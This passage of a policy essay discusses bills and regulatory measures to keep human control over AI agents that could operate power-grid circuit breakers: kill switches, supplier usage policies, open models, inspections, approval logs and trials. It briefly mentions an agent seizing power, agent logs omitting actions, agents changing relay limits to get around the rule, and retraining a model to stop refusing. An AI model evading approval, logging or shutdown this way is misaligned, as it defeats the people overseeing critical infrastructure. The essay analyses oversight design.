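The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also covers shutdown. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit its model in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company could have to pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would also require companies to report incidents and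 preserve forensic records, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* explains. A shutdown order can't recall a command that has already reached the breaker, but it could stop the agent from sending more.

Two other House bills would mainly produce information. The FRONTIER Act would set requirements, including risk-management frameworks, based on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI research their systems complete without human review, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

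| Bill | Main target | Effect on the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building the most capable systems | Cuts deployment by keeping models off the market |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Self-improving models | Cuts deployment, and the chance that an agent takes power for itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutting down a model in an emergency | Mostly limits harm after the first bad action |
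| FRONTIER Act | Developers' risk management | May improve behaviour |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Evidence on automated AI research | None directly |
| House and Senate bills on autonomous weapons | Human control of lethal force | Cut autonomy in the military |
| Senate draft of the defence act | Nuclear launch decisions, among others | Cuts autonomy to nearly zero for launches |
| SB 833 (dead) | Approval of AI actions in state agencies | Would have cut autonomy, except where approval was disruptive |

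SB 833 was the only bill in the table that directly addressed unsupervised use outside the military, and it would not have applied to private utilities.

### Suppliers' usage policies

AI companies already impose something close to a private ban. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, medicine and national security. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review what its models produce for the public in fields such as healthcare and law. A utility that let an OpenAI model operate its circuit breakers without human review would be breaking its contract with OpenAI.

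The supplier can enforce such a term faster than any court, because it can run automated checks on customers' requests and suspend an account within minutes, in any country. But it can't readily find out whether anybody reviewed a command. A tool call that opens a breaker looks the same to OpenAI whether an engineer spent ten minutes on it or the utility's software passed it straight on. Anthropic has the same difficulty when it tries to measure how closely customers supervise their agents.

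A supplier could ask for more, such as proof of who approved each consequential call, and could send auditors to its largest customers. But it has little incentive to do so, because strict checks drive paying customers to competitors. A government customer may also demand that the supplier drop the restriction, as the Pentagon did. These policies therefore work best as a backstop to a law. Regulators could, for example, require suppliers to report customers that appear to run infrastructure unsupervised.

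### Open models, foreign servers and secret programmes

Suppliers have even less control over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Meta's licence terms prohibit using its Llama models to operate critical infrastructure, but Meta can't see what a downloaded copy is doing or switch it off. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing requests, as Song and Qi did with Qwen3-235B.

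Open models don't prevent inspectors from enforcing a ban on *use* at a utility, which can't hide its power lines or move them abroad. An inspector asks what can send a command to the breaker and who approved it, and both questions matter just as much when the model was a free download. The ban can't reach attackers, who wouldn't apply for a licence, so a utility needs secure networks to protect against them.

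The same reasoning covers agents that run on foreign servers. A law that binds the holder of the transmission licence applies wherever the model runs, whereas regulators may find nobody to punish under a law that binds the developer. A national ban would still leave a country exposed to failures abroad, because neighbouring grids share power. In September 2003 a tree caused a fault on a line in Switzerland, and the failures that followed left about 56 million people without power, nearly all of them in Italy. If the Swiss operator had used an unsupervised agent, an Italian ban would not have protected Italy. Countries with connected grids would need a common rule, just as they already need common technical standards.

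A ban is hardest to enforce against states that break it in secret. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union verify treaties. But a single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for human approval, and a government could change it after the inspectors leave. Sanders told Cappelletti that the United States and China could reach an agreement like the one between Reagan and Gorbachev. His comparison fits the giant data centres that train advanced models better than it fits weapons that choose their own targets, because the data centres are hard to hide.

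A ban on autonomous nuclear launch is difficult to verify too, since no government will let a rival inspect its command system. The ban may survive without inspections, because a state that breaks it mostly endangers itself. Breaking a ban on autonomous battlefield weapons could bring a real advantage, and states would have to detect violations by gathering intelligence on their rivals and examining the wreckage of their drones.

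### What an inspector can check

Physical disconnection is the easiest rule to enforce. If data can flow from the control network to the agent but not back, an inspector only has to try sending a signal back. The result doesn't depend on which model the utility uses, how it behaves or whether the operators are tired. The utility has to send every switching command itself, and inspections have to be repeated and unannounced because someone could still reconnect the two sides with a maintenance laptop. This burden is modest for lines that could cause a regional blackout.

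Where an agent can send commands to the circuit breakers, the law should make someone with a professional licence responsible for reviewing those commands. Control-room operators already need certification in North America, and doctors need it nearly everywhere. Operators who could lose their certification for approving commands unread have a reason to refuse more commands than they can review. Managers who assign such a workload should also face a penalty.

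Logs let an inspector check whether the utility followed the rule, provided that the utility can't edit them. The inspector should start from the breakers, which count their own movements, and ask for the approval behind each movement, because the agent's log may leave some out. If 1% of movements lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

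Incident reports are the weakest of these tools on their own, since they rely on a company to give evidence against itself. The reporting system deleted from SB 833 would have allowed four hours to report an urgent continuing threat, 24 for a death or serious injury and 72 for a major disruption. These deadlines were sensible, but the fine of $500 a week was a weak deterrent. US aviation does better by rewarding honesty: pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A grid regulator could offer the same deal for near misses and keep its heavy fines for those that utilities conceal.

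### How to tell whether a ban works

Years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a ban works. At the invented grid's rate of 0.06 expected catastrophes a year, the chance of ten years without one is 55% even with no ban. A ban that cut the rate to 0.001 would raise that chance to 99%, which is less than double.

Regulators could learn much more from unapproved breaker movements and near misses. They could randomly choose half of the 300 utilities that have an agent and apply the ban to them a year before the others. If the early group then had 20 near misses and the other group had 60, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Both groups would need to start reporting well before the ban, because a new reporting rule makes incidents appear to rise. Unannounced inspections would show whether the early group had become safer or had stopped reporting.

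The trial should also measure how long customers go without power, since slower switching may prolong outages from ordinary faults, and track how often relay limits change. If unapproved switching fell but the agents began changing relay limits ten times as often, the utilities would be getting around the clause.
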